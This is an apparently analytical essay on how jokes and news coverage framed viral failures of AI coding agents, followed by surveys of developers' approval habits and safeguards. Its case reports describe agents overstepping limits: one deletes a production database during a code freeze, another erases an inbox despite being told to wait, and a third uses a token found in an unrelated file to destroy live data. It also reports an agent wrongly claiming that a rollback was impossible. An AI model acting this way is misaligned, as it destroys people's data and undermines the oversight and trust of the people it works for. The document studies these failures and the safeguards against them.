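Ridicule is probably a worse guide to failures that nobody sees, because people can't joke about a failure until someone notices it. An agent that quietly switches off a safety check gives people less to laugh at than one that empties a folder and reports success. Participants surveyed by Mittal and colleagues tended to rate more serious types of failure as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61), and they rated bypassing a security control as the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5.

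### In the news

There is less evidence about journalists. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news stories about AI across countries and describes a "cautionary bias" in North American ones. But a cautionary tale can be comic or grave, and no known study examines how journalists tell stories about agent failures in particular.

The lists of "AI fails" that Trifunović and colleagues used contained more than a hundred examples, but only about fifty remained after the researchers removed repeats. Someone who read several of these entertainment pieces would therefore have seen many of the same blunders repeatedly, and might have thought such blunders were more common than they were.

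*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases in which agents deleted production databases and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. According to its introduction, most discussion of these incidents was still about whether the model should have known better or the software around it should have blocked the command. If that is right, a serious article about an agent's poor judgement may teach readers no more about backups than a joke about the incident does.

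### Do joking threads contain safety advice?

No known study counts how often people tell agent failures as jokes, or compares how much practical safety advice appears in joking and serious threads. The closest study concerns OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their files and online services. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found 162 that raised a concrete security concern. From the 1,787 comments on those posts, they extracted 543 suggestions for reducing the risk, such as isolating the assistant, limiting its access and requiring human approval.

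While checking the suggestions, Akhond and colleagues discarded comments that were jokes or vague opinions. They say these were common but give no number. So people joke and give good advice under the same posts, but comparing the two would require the discarded comments as well as the suggestions.

| Study | What the researchers recorded about humour | What they recorded about precautions |
|---|---|---|
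| Kuutila and colleagues | The theory of humour that fitted each joke | Nothing |
| Dorofeeva and Lammar | Themes of 60 memes | Nothing |
| Baltes and colleagues | Sarcasm in 155 posts | Countermeasures to slop in 226 posts |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Sarcastic replies, within a category of 11 discussions | Nothing about safeguards |
| Mittal and colleagues | Nothing | Remedies that survey participants proposed |
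| Akhond and colleagues | Nothing, having removed the jokes | 543 suggestions |

Only Baltes and colleagues coded both sarcasm and countermeasures in the same posts. If the two were unrelated, about 36 posts would contain both (155 × 226 ÷ 978). A lower count would mean that sarcastic posts are less likely than others to include practical advice, and a higher count would mean that they are more likely to. The paper does not give the count, but the researchers have published their coded posts, so anyone could work it out.

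Posts about countermeasures and posts about the limits of AI tools were almost equally common (226 and 227), but sarcasm appeared more often in posts about the limits. Sarcastic developers therefore seem to have complained about the tools more than they proposed remedies, though the difference might be only a few posts. The countermeasures also had little to do with accidents. A typical one was to refuse code submissions of more than 500 lines, which saves reviewers time but does not protect files.

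A count of single posts would also miss the advice other people give in reply to a joke. Suppose a puppy joke about a deletion draws 400 comments, 20 of which recommend a safeguard, while a plain report of the same deletion draws 50 comments, 10 of which recommend one. The joke's thread contains twice as much advice, but advice makes up only 5% of its comments, compared with 20% for the plain report. Someone who reads every comment would find more advice under the joke, but someone who reads only the first ten would probably find less.

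### What readers do afterwards

Even a perfect count would show only which framings occur with which advice. It couldn't show that one causes the other, because a frightening accident may attract both jokes and advice. Comparing a comic and a plain thread about the same accident would help, but the two threads might still attract different people.

Most of the audience leaves no trace. A developer who laughs at Biscuit and then sets up a backup, or turns on automatic approval, has no reason to announce it. People who do comment may recommend a sandbox without using one. An upvote could mean that the voter found the joke funny, agreed with the advice or had the same thing happen to them.

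Posts can show that some users think about access before anything goes wrong. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) includes 2,425 posts about what OpenClaw could access, 30% of which described exposure to risk from the access users had granted, rather than harm they had suffered. One user had put the assistant on a rented server so it could not access their files.

In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the agent's instructions as a long-term remedy, at 36% of the remedies they proposed. Those who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. People reading about someone else's accident also imagine it, so a story might prompt them to think of changing permissions, which is the stronger safeguard. But the participants had read plain scenarios about 150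 words long, and proposing a remedy in a survey takes less effort than setting one up.

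## Case reports of failures that went viral

Forum posts rarely show what anyone fixed afterwards. Five incidents are better documented because the people affected wrote about them publicly and some of the companies involved replied. All five spread widely between July 2025 and September 2026, and people joked about them all. Many of the details, though, come only from the person whose data was lost.

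### Replit and Jason Lemkin's database

Jason Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025, he spent over 100 hours building an app with Replit's coding agent. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted his live production database. SaaStr says he lost 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in the product enforced them. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customers, so an agent working on the test version could delete the real records. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, but Fortune reported that he recovered the data anyway.

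Much of the comedy came from the agent's confession. It wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty results, called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and added, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. At first he was angry and asked how anyone could use such a tool for live systems. SaaStr later called the incident "a bit of a crazy story" and added a winking face.

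The Stack (2025), a technology news site, mocked Lemkin. Its report began "A vibe-coding CEO managed to delete the production database", which blamed him for a deletion he was the victim of. The site asked whether he was stupid, gullible or trolling, and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. The point about rollback was a fair criticism of how he handled the recovery, but reading about the feature would not have prevented the deletion.

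The experts in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* commented on more than Lemkin's case. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, thought every vendor's agents had the same weakness. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, said organisations should apply the controls that professional developers already know. SaaStr asked "Our fault?" and explained that nobody there had imagined that the two databases were the same.

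Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised to separate development from production data. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation had reached public testing. PulseAugur, a news feed that carries Replit's blog posts, lists the launch announcements for both features. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

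The repair removed the route the agent had used to reach the live records, but SaaStr still considered a true code freeze impossible to enforce. Lemkin's own change was smaller. He told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent that said his data was gone.

### OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Akhond and colleagues studied, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted hundreds of them. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut it down there.

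Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. OpenClaw then compressed the session record to make room and lost her instruction to wait. This diagnosis is hers alone, but if it is right, the cause was systematic, because any user could lose a written instruction in the same way.

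Yue made most of the jokes in this case herself. She wrote that nothing humbles you like telling an agent to confirm before acting and then "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox." When someone asked whether she had been testing the system or had made a rookie mistake, she replied, "Rookie mistake tbh." Her job title made the story funnier, and she joked about that too: "Turns out alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment." The product, OpenClaw, already had a comic image. Its project page has a lobster emblem and the slogan "EXFOLIATE! EXFOLIATE!"

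Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Serious retellings were not always more accurate. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an OECD entry in a register of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary in which the agent simply ignored her commands. The summary leaves out the compression, which Yue had explained under her joke. At a technology conference, the researcher Kate Crawford said that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox.

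Yue blamed her own overconfidence. One reader suspected she had missed some instructions telling the agent to be proactive, though she had already deleted all those she could find. Her self-mockery led some people to blame more than just the user. Ahmed asked what hope there was for everyone else if a specialist at Meta could not manage an agent. Readers probably find it harder to feel superior when the victim is an expert.

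OpenClaw (2026) published release notes for a version numbered 24 February, the day after Yue's post. The version added more stop commands, including "please stop", "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and phrases in several other languages. The notes do not mention Yue, and the developers may have planned the change earlier. The new commands would help someone trying to halt an agent from a phone, but the notes list nothing that would prevent an instruction like hers from being lost during a long session.

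The agent apologised, promised it would not happen again and reported that it had saved Yue's approval rule to its memory. That rule was another written instruction, like the one that had just failed. Yue did not say in her posts whether she later restricted the agent's access.

### Alexey Grigorev's course site

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. He managed its website with Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from written descriptions and records what it has built in a state file. Terraform's destroy command deletes every system recorded in that file.

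In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he described a series of small decisions. He wanted a new project to share the old site's cloud network to save money. Claude Code recommended keeping the two separate, but he rejected the advice. He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began building about a hundred components. Claude Code was running without permission prompts, so the work started before he registered how many there were.

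Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the new components. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so the list of things to destroy now described the live site. The agent proposed running the destroy command instead of deleting items one by one, and Grigorev agreed. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the nightly backups that Amazon's cloud service had stored with it. Amazon still had a hidden copy, which it restored about a day later, after he paid for a higher level of support.

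A reader asked in the comments under Alexey Grigorev's newsletter post whether an automatic check before deletions would have helped. Grigorev thought the accident would most likely have happened anyway, because he had seen the destroy command and been fine with it.

Grigorev told the story in two ways. His post on X began with Claude Code wiping the database, and deepakness copied it as an "AI horror" in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. dsr12 (2026) linked to the newsletter on Hacker News under the title *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*. In that title Grigorev dropped the database, and the joke was the anticlimax of the bill. A reader who saw only the headline would blame a different party depending on the version.

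Many readers blamed him. On Hacker News, one called it "insane" to look at Terraform's plan after the work had begun. Another wrote, "Measure nonce and cut thrice!", mocking him but also referring to the safeguard he had skipped. A commenter on the newsletter asked if he also blogged whenever he accidentally erased a server. A critic wrote that a teacher should have known Amazon deletes such backups along with the database. Others thanked him for his honesty, and one defended him with a programmer's joke about deleting "someone else's dignity".

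Commenters also gave a lot of advice, some of it poor. One reader posted a numbered list of missing safeguards. Another thought the list read like unchecked AI output and found faults in three of the items, one of which would have left Terraform unable to build anything if followed literally. The first reader accepted the criticism and proposed separate accounts for the agent and for Terraform. Anyone who had copied the list before that exchange would have missed the corrections. Several other commenters were advertising their own products.

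Grigorev's repairs are the best documented of any victim's in these five cases, though he is the only source for them. He turned on two settings that block deletion of the database. A script now exports a copy every night to storage that neither the database nor Terraform controls. He also gave the new project its own Terraform files. He decided against a separate cloud account for live data because it would be too much work for one person. He admitted that he was still overconfident about Terraform. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic is known to have made any changes afterward.

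In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) quotes the coder's hope that others would learn from his mistakes and adopt safeguards. The coder also wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He joked about the accident and took the blame, but still treated it as a reason to redesign his system.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, with an Anthropic model, for a routine job in a test environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted his data.

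The agent needed an access token to do this, a kind of password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, apparently along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings.

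Crane blamed the incident on "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". In his view, Cursor had advertised protections that failed, and Railway had let a single command destroy live data without confirmation. He did not tell the story as a joke, and he rejected the version he summed up as "AI deleted some data, oops".

But he also put the agent's confession in his title, and the confession was good comic material. The agent began by quoting one of its own rules, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and admitted that it had guessed. Others picked up on the confession, including Mallett (2026), who ended the headline of *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* with "Then Apologized". The article also wrongly named Anthropic as Cursor's operator, which would mislead anyone trying to work out which company should fix what.

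Developers on the forum for the FreeBSD operating system discussed the accident in a thread that borrowed Crane's title, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. One compared the agent to a frustrated employee and proposed better working conditions for "our AI workers". Another objected to the word "confess" because a language model only predicts text: "you might as well say 'my tarot deck confessed to me'". The tarot joke has a serious point, since the agent wrote its account afterwards, when Crane asked for one, which makes the text weak evidence of why it acted.

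Even Railway opened its response with a joke. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab compared the agent with "Son of Anton", a television AI that deletes its makers' code. The experiments on service recovery suggest that companies can annoy customers by mocking their own failures, but Railway's joke was about the AI.

The rest of the post was a technical account that confirmed the command and the token, so the core of this story does not rest on Crane's word alone. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab disagreed and listed kinds of token with narrower powers, but conceded that Railway's set-up process had not made the right choice obvious.

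Many readers nevertheless blamed Crane. Someone on the FreeBSD forum wrote, "Play stupid games, win stupid prizes." One commenter on Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) asked why anybody would let an agent delete volumes, though Crane had not known he was allowing it. Another blamed "vibe coders" who approve everything automatically.

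Railway recovered the data by 27 April. Customers had always had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletion commands sent by software took effect at once. Railway extended the delay to those commands and to the backups, and promised to make it clearer what each token could do. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. In his post, Crane described rebuilding bookings from payment records and calling a lawyer, but listed no changes to his own systems.

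There is also direct evidence of a bystander taking a precaution after this incident. A Railway customer, sungkhum, linked to Crane's post to start the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. In one reply, a reader wrote, "after reading that post I added this template to my project", and explained that the template supplements Railway's standard backups. Another reader concluded that anyone who did not keep such a key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. Both had read Crane's serious account, so their responses don't show what effect a joke would have had.

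### Forty-eight thousand files

In September 2026 a developer called Craig reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from his working project in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says he had given the agent eleven repair jobs and the first ten had gone well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project in which the agent could test changes without touching the originals.

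The mirror contained 614 Windows folder links, which looked like ordinary folders but led to folders in the real project. The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror, and the script followed the links and emptied the real folders. The script recorded 55,550 deletions, including 7,332 files in the mirror. The remaining 48,218 matched Craig's figure for the real project.

The script also damaged the folder where Git kept the project's history, and Craig had no up-to-date copy on another machine. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody had independently confirmed the loss. The only source for its size and cause is Craig's post, which has since disappeared from Reddit.

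The comedy came from the message the agent sent when it had finished, which told Craig by name to stop and read, and admitted that the agent had broken something. TechRadar covered the story twice. The first report, *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, called the accident "a terrifying warning" but also made a film joke, "Gone in 103 seconds", and described Craig as "hapless". Two days later, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) put the agent's apology in the headline and summarised the story as "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", using a crude acronym which means that somebody who asked for trouble got it. TechRadar thus presented the same accident both as a danger to everybody and as something Craig deserved.

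Reddit users wrote more than 1,400 replies in five days. A bot that summarises such discussions reported that everyone was laughing at Claude's frank message, but that commenters blamed Craig for ignoring basic practice. Readers told him to use Git and to send his files regularly to a remote service. He had been using Git, but had no copy outside the folder that the agent emptied.

Claude Code's sandbox was not an easy option for him because, as Antipov points out, it did not work on Windows without an added Linux system. None of the reports describes a repair by Craig or Anthropic.

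### What made people laugh

| Incident | Main source of comedy | Whom many readers blamed | Known change by the user | Known change by a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent's confession; mocking coverage of Lemkin | Lemkin, though experts blamed the technology and missing controls | Would challenge an agent's claims about recovery | Separate databases and a planning mode |
| OpenClaw | Yue's self-mockery | Yue, who blamed herself; commentators also blamed agents in general | None reported | More stop phrases, with no stated link to her case |
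| Grigorev | His self-mockery; readers' replies | Grigorev | Independent backups, deletion blocks and a separate project | None known |
| PocketOS | The agent's confession; readers' replies | Crane, though some readers blamed Railway | None reported | A 48-hour delay on deletions and backups |
| 48,000 files | The agent's message; headlines | Craig | None reported | None known |

These stories usually portray the agent as something like a bad employee who panics, breaks a rule and then grovels. Research on calling software an employee is therefore more relevant than research on cuteness, at least to the most famous accidents. The stories rarely portray the agent as a puppy or toddler, so they offer little evidence on pet-like framing.

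People joked about these failures without waiting to learn whether the data was recovered. None of the jokes in the FreeBSD thread mentions that PocketOS got its data back, and nobody has reported a recovery in Craig's case. The loss only had to seem benign to strangers, who had lost nothing. Still, Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all recovered their data, so anyone who followed these stories to the end would have heard several reassuring endings.

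An agent's confession does not make a story go viral by itself. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google forum, Saw_Moe shared the agent's confession to "a critical mistake" that had deleted a whole web application. A staff member apologised and passed the report to engineers. Saw_Moe was an ordinary user asking for help, without Yue's job title or Lemkin's daily audience.

### Advice to the user, advice to the vendor

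The most common advice in the replies, to keep backups, was good but too brief to be much use, because three of the victims thought they had some form of backup. Grigorev had nightly snapshots, Crane had Railway's volume backups and Craig had his Git history. In each case, the deletion also put the backup out of the owner's reach. More useful advice would be to keep a copy that the agent cannot access and to practise restoring it, but few of the jokes included this.

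One FreeBSD user said he confined his agent to a single project and kept three backups on remote services and three at home. Another user pointed out that a busy database is harder to copy than a folder of code. A solo developer can set up the first user's system in an afternoon, but a company processing thousands of transactions an hour needs help from its hosting provider.

Crane wanted vendors to require confirmations that an agent could not complete by itself, limit the powers of tokens, and store backups away from the original data. He also wanted them to publish how quickly they could restore lost data, and to stop relying on written rules that a model is supposed to follow. These demands deal with systematic risk, since they would protect people who never read his post.

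Railway met some of these demands by delaying deletions for 48 hours instead of requiring confirmation. Its customers run scripts that delete things with nobody present, and a compulsory confirmation would have broken those scripts. The delay lets them keep running and still gives a person time to notice a mistake. This is arguably the better design, given how readily people approve prompts.

An existing Railway feature shows how a default can protect a developer who hasn't learned to take precautions. In May 2026, a customer with no backup posted *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) after Railway's own agent had apparently erased a damaged volume. Railway's support bot replied that the deletion had never taken place because the product had held the agent's changes for review and they had since been discarded.

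Two months later, another customer lost data despite Railway's delay on deleting volumes. denseflux (2026) reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that Railway's agent had connected new software to the wrong database, which overwrote the live data. The delay did not help because the volume was never deleted. The support bot advised the customer to switch on backups, then said that his cheaper plan did not include them. A vendor's defaults protect all its customers against failures the vendor has foreseen, while an independent copy also protects its owner against other failures. People who only mock the user for having no backup overlook the protection that defaults can provide, but a user who waits for the vendor to act still has no independent copy.

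### "The algorithm did it"

At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, cited what happened to Yue's inbox and asked how anyone could safely delegate work to agents. She warned of "accountability laundering", in which a company dismisses a failure by saying that "the algorithm did it". Ahmed writes that Crawford wants full transparency, with an audit of the whole process to establish what went wrong and who was responsible.

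Comic framing could contribute to this kind of laundering even if nobody intends it. "An AI agent wiped a database, then apologised" reads as a complete story, with a culprit and a show of remorse, but it leaves out the company that issued the token and the one that advertised the guardrails. Crane insisted on naming both vendors to try to put them back in the story.

The vendors in these five cases mostly did not behave as Crawford feared. Masad did not blame the algorithm, and Railway changed its product even though Abdelwahab wrote that a "next word predictor" would do what such machines do. In a later, more troubling case that attracted no jokes, denseflux asked for his data and the support bot refused because Railway does not restore data after "user-initiated actions". It said these included actions by Railway's agent on his behalf. A company can apparently escape responsibility by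 blaming the customer for the agent's mistake, as well as by blaming the agent. Nolan reports that Amazon similarly described an outage involving its own coding tool as "user error".

Agunbiade (2026), an engineer at the infrastructure company Gruntwork, takes the opposing view in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?*, a response to Grigorev's accident. Agunbiade argues that AI has not changed accountability, and that the engineer in charge is "still on the hook" when a live system fails. Grigorev agreed that Claude was not to blame. This view is useful in practice because engineers who accept responsibility have a reason to change their own settings.

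The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Crawford is concerned with companies that avoid answering for their products, and Agunbiade with engineers who might avoid answering for their systems. Blame should depend on who could have prevented the accident with what they knew. Grigorev could have checked the state file and kept the projects apart, as the agent had advised. Crane could have stored his token more carefully, but only Railway could have delayed the deletion or shown him what the token allowed. Mocking the user is therefore fairer in some of these cases than in others, but people who replied seldom made that distinction.

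### Chosen because they spread

This section covers these five cases because millions of people heard of them, which limits what they can show. Other accidents from the same period had equally comic headlines. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* quotes the agent's reply as "Sorry, typo", and the same site published *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. A different set of five cases might have included more repairs, or none.

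To test whether jokes affected the repairs, researchers would need a group of equally severe accidents that people discussed without humour, but no such group exists. The closest comparison is a single pair of accidents at Railway. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that he had used the same delete command on the wrong volume and lost his production data. He described the accident plainly and blamed himself. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay covered only the website. The thread ended without recording any recovery or repair.

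Crane's post described the same missing delay, and Railway added it within days. Publicity was probably the reason, but the two reports also differed in other ways. Crane accused Railway, tagged its chief executive, had customers who were stranded and could blame an AI agent. Most importantly, his post was not a joke. The comparison suggests that public attention can get a known fault repaired, but it doesn't show that the attention has to be comic. Jokes may have helped his story spread, but nobody has measured how much of its audience came from them.

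The cases are better at ruling out simple claims about the effect of laughter. Replit, Railway and Grigorev all made substantial repairs while people were mocking them or their customers, so laughter did not prevent repairs. It did not guarantee them either, since Craig's story was among the funniest and no repair is on record. There is little evidence of what most of the audience did. Yue's post had nearly 10 million views, but across all the cases the record contains only one Railway customer who mentioned adding a backup.

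## Surveys and interviews with developers

Most people who read about an agent accident leave no public record of what they did next, but researchers can ask them. In three studies from 2026, researchers asked developers how they supervise agents, what precautions they take and what makes them more or less careful. None of the studies covered jokes, but they can show whether developers who know about accidents are more careful.

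### How many developers use agents

The number of people with a practical reason to care about agent accidents has grown quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on the programming Q&A site's April 2026 survey, which drew about 1,100 responses. Among respondents, 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in the company's 2025 survey, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%.

The figure in JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) is much higher. Between May and July 2026, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains counted only people whose jobs involve coding, while Stack Overflow's respondents included students, researchers and executives. JetBrains also set quotas by region and reweighted more than 15,000 responses to resemble the world's developers, though it sells programming tools, including coding agents. Stack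 Overflow relies on volunteers. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the company promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) summarises that larger survey, which had over 30,000 responses. Among people who used AI, 66% used coding agents. Only 20% used AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. The 20% figure probably understates how many people could lose live data, because accidents often start during safer tasks. For example, Crane's agent was working in a test environment when it deleted his customers' bookings.

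Most developers say they supervise their agents. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) found that 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, while only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. An unwanted deletion is hard to catch by checking output, because it leaves none to inspect. A developer who insists on approving every change may still approve some without reading them.

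### The people behind the 203 responses

To study this gap between approving and reading, Wu and colleagues recruited users of coding agents over five weeks in August and September 2026. Social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, brought in 492 submissions, and another 91 came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive six dollars, which also attracts bots and people who click through a form only for the money.

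| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 583 |
| Incomplete, duplicate, failed attention check, self-declared bot or similar | 122 | 461 |
| Finished in under 13 minutes | 251 | 210 |
| Suspicious when the researchers read it | 7 | 203 |

The time limit removed the most responses. Completion times for the social media responses fell into a fast group and a slow group, and a response that took about 13 minutes was equally likely to belong to either. One of the last seven responses removed contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

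Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed some genuine responses. Developers who rush through a survey may also rush through permission prompts, so the remaining sample may over-represent careful developers. Nobody can check whether it does, but the time limit removed no one from Prolific, and the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups.

The 203 people who remained had used agents for a median of 12 months, and about half used them daily. Nearly two-thirds lived in the United States. 38% worked on live systems, and 32% worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm.

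### Asking for approval, then giving it

The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions. This works only if somebody reads the prompt. Fewer restricted what their agents could access (53%) or required extra human review of high-risk changes (50%), and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

The researchers asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). A quick approval can be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless, so the 64% are not all reckless, but the seven types also included destructive commands.

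Developers who read their agents' code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving their agents' actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Code review would not have saved the bicycle shop's invoices, because Git ignored them, so their deletion would not have appeared among the code changes.

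Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, less often approved destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission prompt that listed the 2,300 files to be deleted might help for the same reason, though nobody in this survey tested one.

### Knowing about incidents

The result most relevant to agent stories is a comparison between developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents and developers who reported none.

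| | Often approved some actions without close review | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of an incident or concerning practice | 103 (70%) | 44 | 147 |
| Knew of none | 20 (43%) | 26 | 46 |

Researchers often express such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. Among developers who knew of an incident, the odds of lax approval were 103 ÷ 44, or about 2.34. Among those who knew of none, they were 20 ÷ 26, or about 0.77. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 3.04. The paper gives 3.02, probably because its statistical method estimates the ratio slightly differently. Developers who knew of an incident were about 1.6 times as likely to be lax (70% against 43%), not three times as likely, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages.

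Wu and colleagues then adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents and for how they had joined the survey. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.32 to 5.78. The association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be fairly weak or very strong. The interval is wide partly because few respondents knew of no incident.

The survey covered awareness of security and privacy incidents and concerning practices, but not jokes or how anyone had told the story. Some of the 147 may have read a security bulletin, others may have seen a meme, and others may have noticed a problem in their own project. Someone who knew only about Lemkin's lost database might not have counted it, since the agent neither leaked private data nor let in an attacker. So the result cannot show that developers laughed off what they had heard, but it is some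 evidence against the hope that spreading the news, in any tone, is enough to make people read their prompts.

### How heavy use could explain the gap

Developers who use agents all day see more discussion of agents, so they hear about more incidents. They also face more permission prompts, which gives them more reason to stop reading the prompts. Heavy use could therefore make developers both more aware of incidents and more careless about approvals, even if neither affected the other.

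Adjusting for frequency of use should remove this effect, but only to the extent that the survey measured use accurately. One daily user might ask an agent a single question while another runs it for nine hours. The invented figures below show what could happen among 200 daily users if awareness made no difference to how either light or heavy users behave.

| Daily users (invented figures) | Lax among those who knew of an incident | Lax among those who knew of none |
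|---|---|---|
| 100 light users | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| 100 heavy users | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All 200 | 87 of 140 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |

The combined odds ratio is (87 × 37) ÷ (53 × 23), or about 2.6, close to the adjusted figure in the real survey. Adjusting for "daily use" would not reduce it, because all 200 people gave the same answer. However, the example depends on a large difference between light and heavy users, and a smaller one would explain only part of the gap.

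The word "often" also makes survey answers hard to compare, because developers may use it to describe a count rather than a share. A developer who approves 20 of 200 prompts a day without close review may say she often does so, while one who approves three of six that way may say he sometimes does, even though she is more careful, skipping close review on 10% of her prompts compared with his 50%.

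Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who approve carelessly may know of more incidents because they have had more themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may have moved their attention from approval prompts to the agent's work, but they did not test this. In the survey, 57% said they watched their agent's output and stepped in when needed. Stories about other people's accidents might also reassure developers, as near misses sometimes do.

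More encouragingly, some developers who look lax in the survey may have responded well to the incidents they heard about. For example, a developer might hear about the PocketOS accident, move her agent into a sandbox with no access to live data, and then stop reading most prompts. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to compare the safeguards of people who knew of incidents with those of people who didn't. Wu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

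### Worry without safeguards

Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets (68%), having excessive permissions (64%) or running unsafe commands (62%). The researchers tested 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard and found no reliable link in any of them.

A survey of about 200 people can miss weak links, and there is less variation to study when most of them are worried. In the same survey, however, concern was linked to privacy habits in 11 of 72 pairings. For instance, worried developers were more likely to remove sensitive details before prompting. Worry may affect small, immediate actions more than settings that people have to plan or that an employer controls.

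If concern has little to do with who uses safeguards, then lowering it with jokes that trivialise mishaps, or raising it with grim reports, may not change safeguard use much. This is only suggestive, because comparing worried and relaxed people at one moment may not show what happens when one person becomes more worried.

The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did. The researchers also examined 110 pairings of a development activity with a safeguard and found no reliable link between how much autonomy developers gave their agents and their use of safeguards.

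Answers to an open question suggest what might work better than worry. The researchers coded 175 people's answers about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Of these people, 66% wanted agents to work more reliably, and 59% wanted limits on what agents could do, a clearer view of what they were doing or a way to undo their actions. Only 19% mentioned being able to reverse or contain mistakes, although this is what Grigorev and Crane needed most.

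### Horror stories and habit

Salerno and colleagues come closest to showing how a story changes someone's behaviour. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more to see whether the same patterns appeared in a larger group. One interviewee said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. The paper does not describe the stories or report how many survey respondents had reacted the same way.

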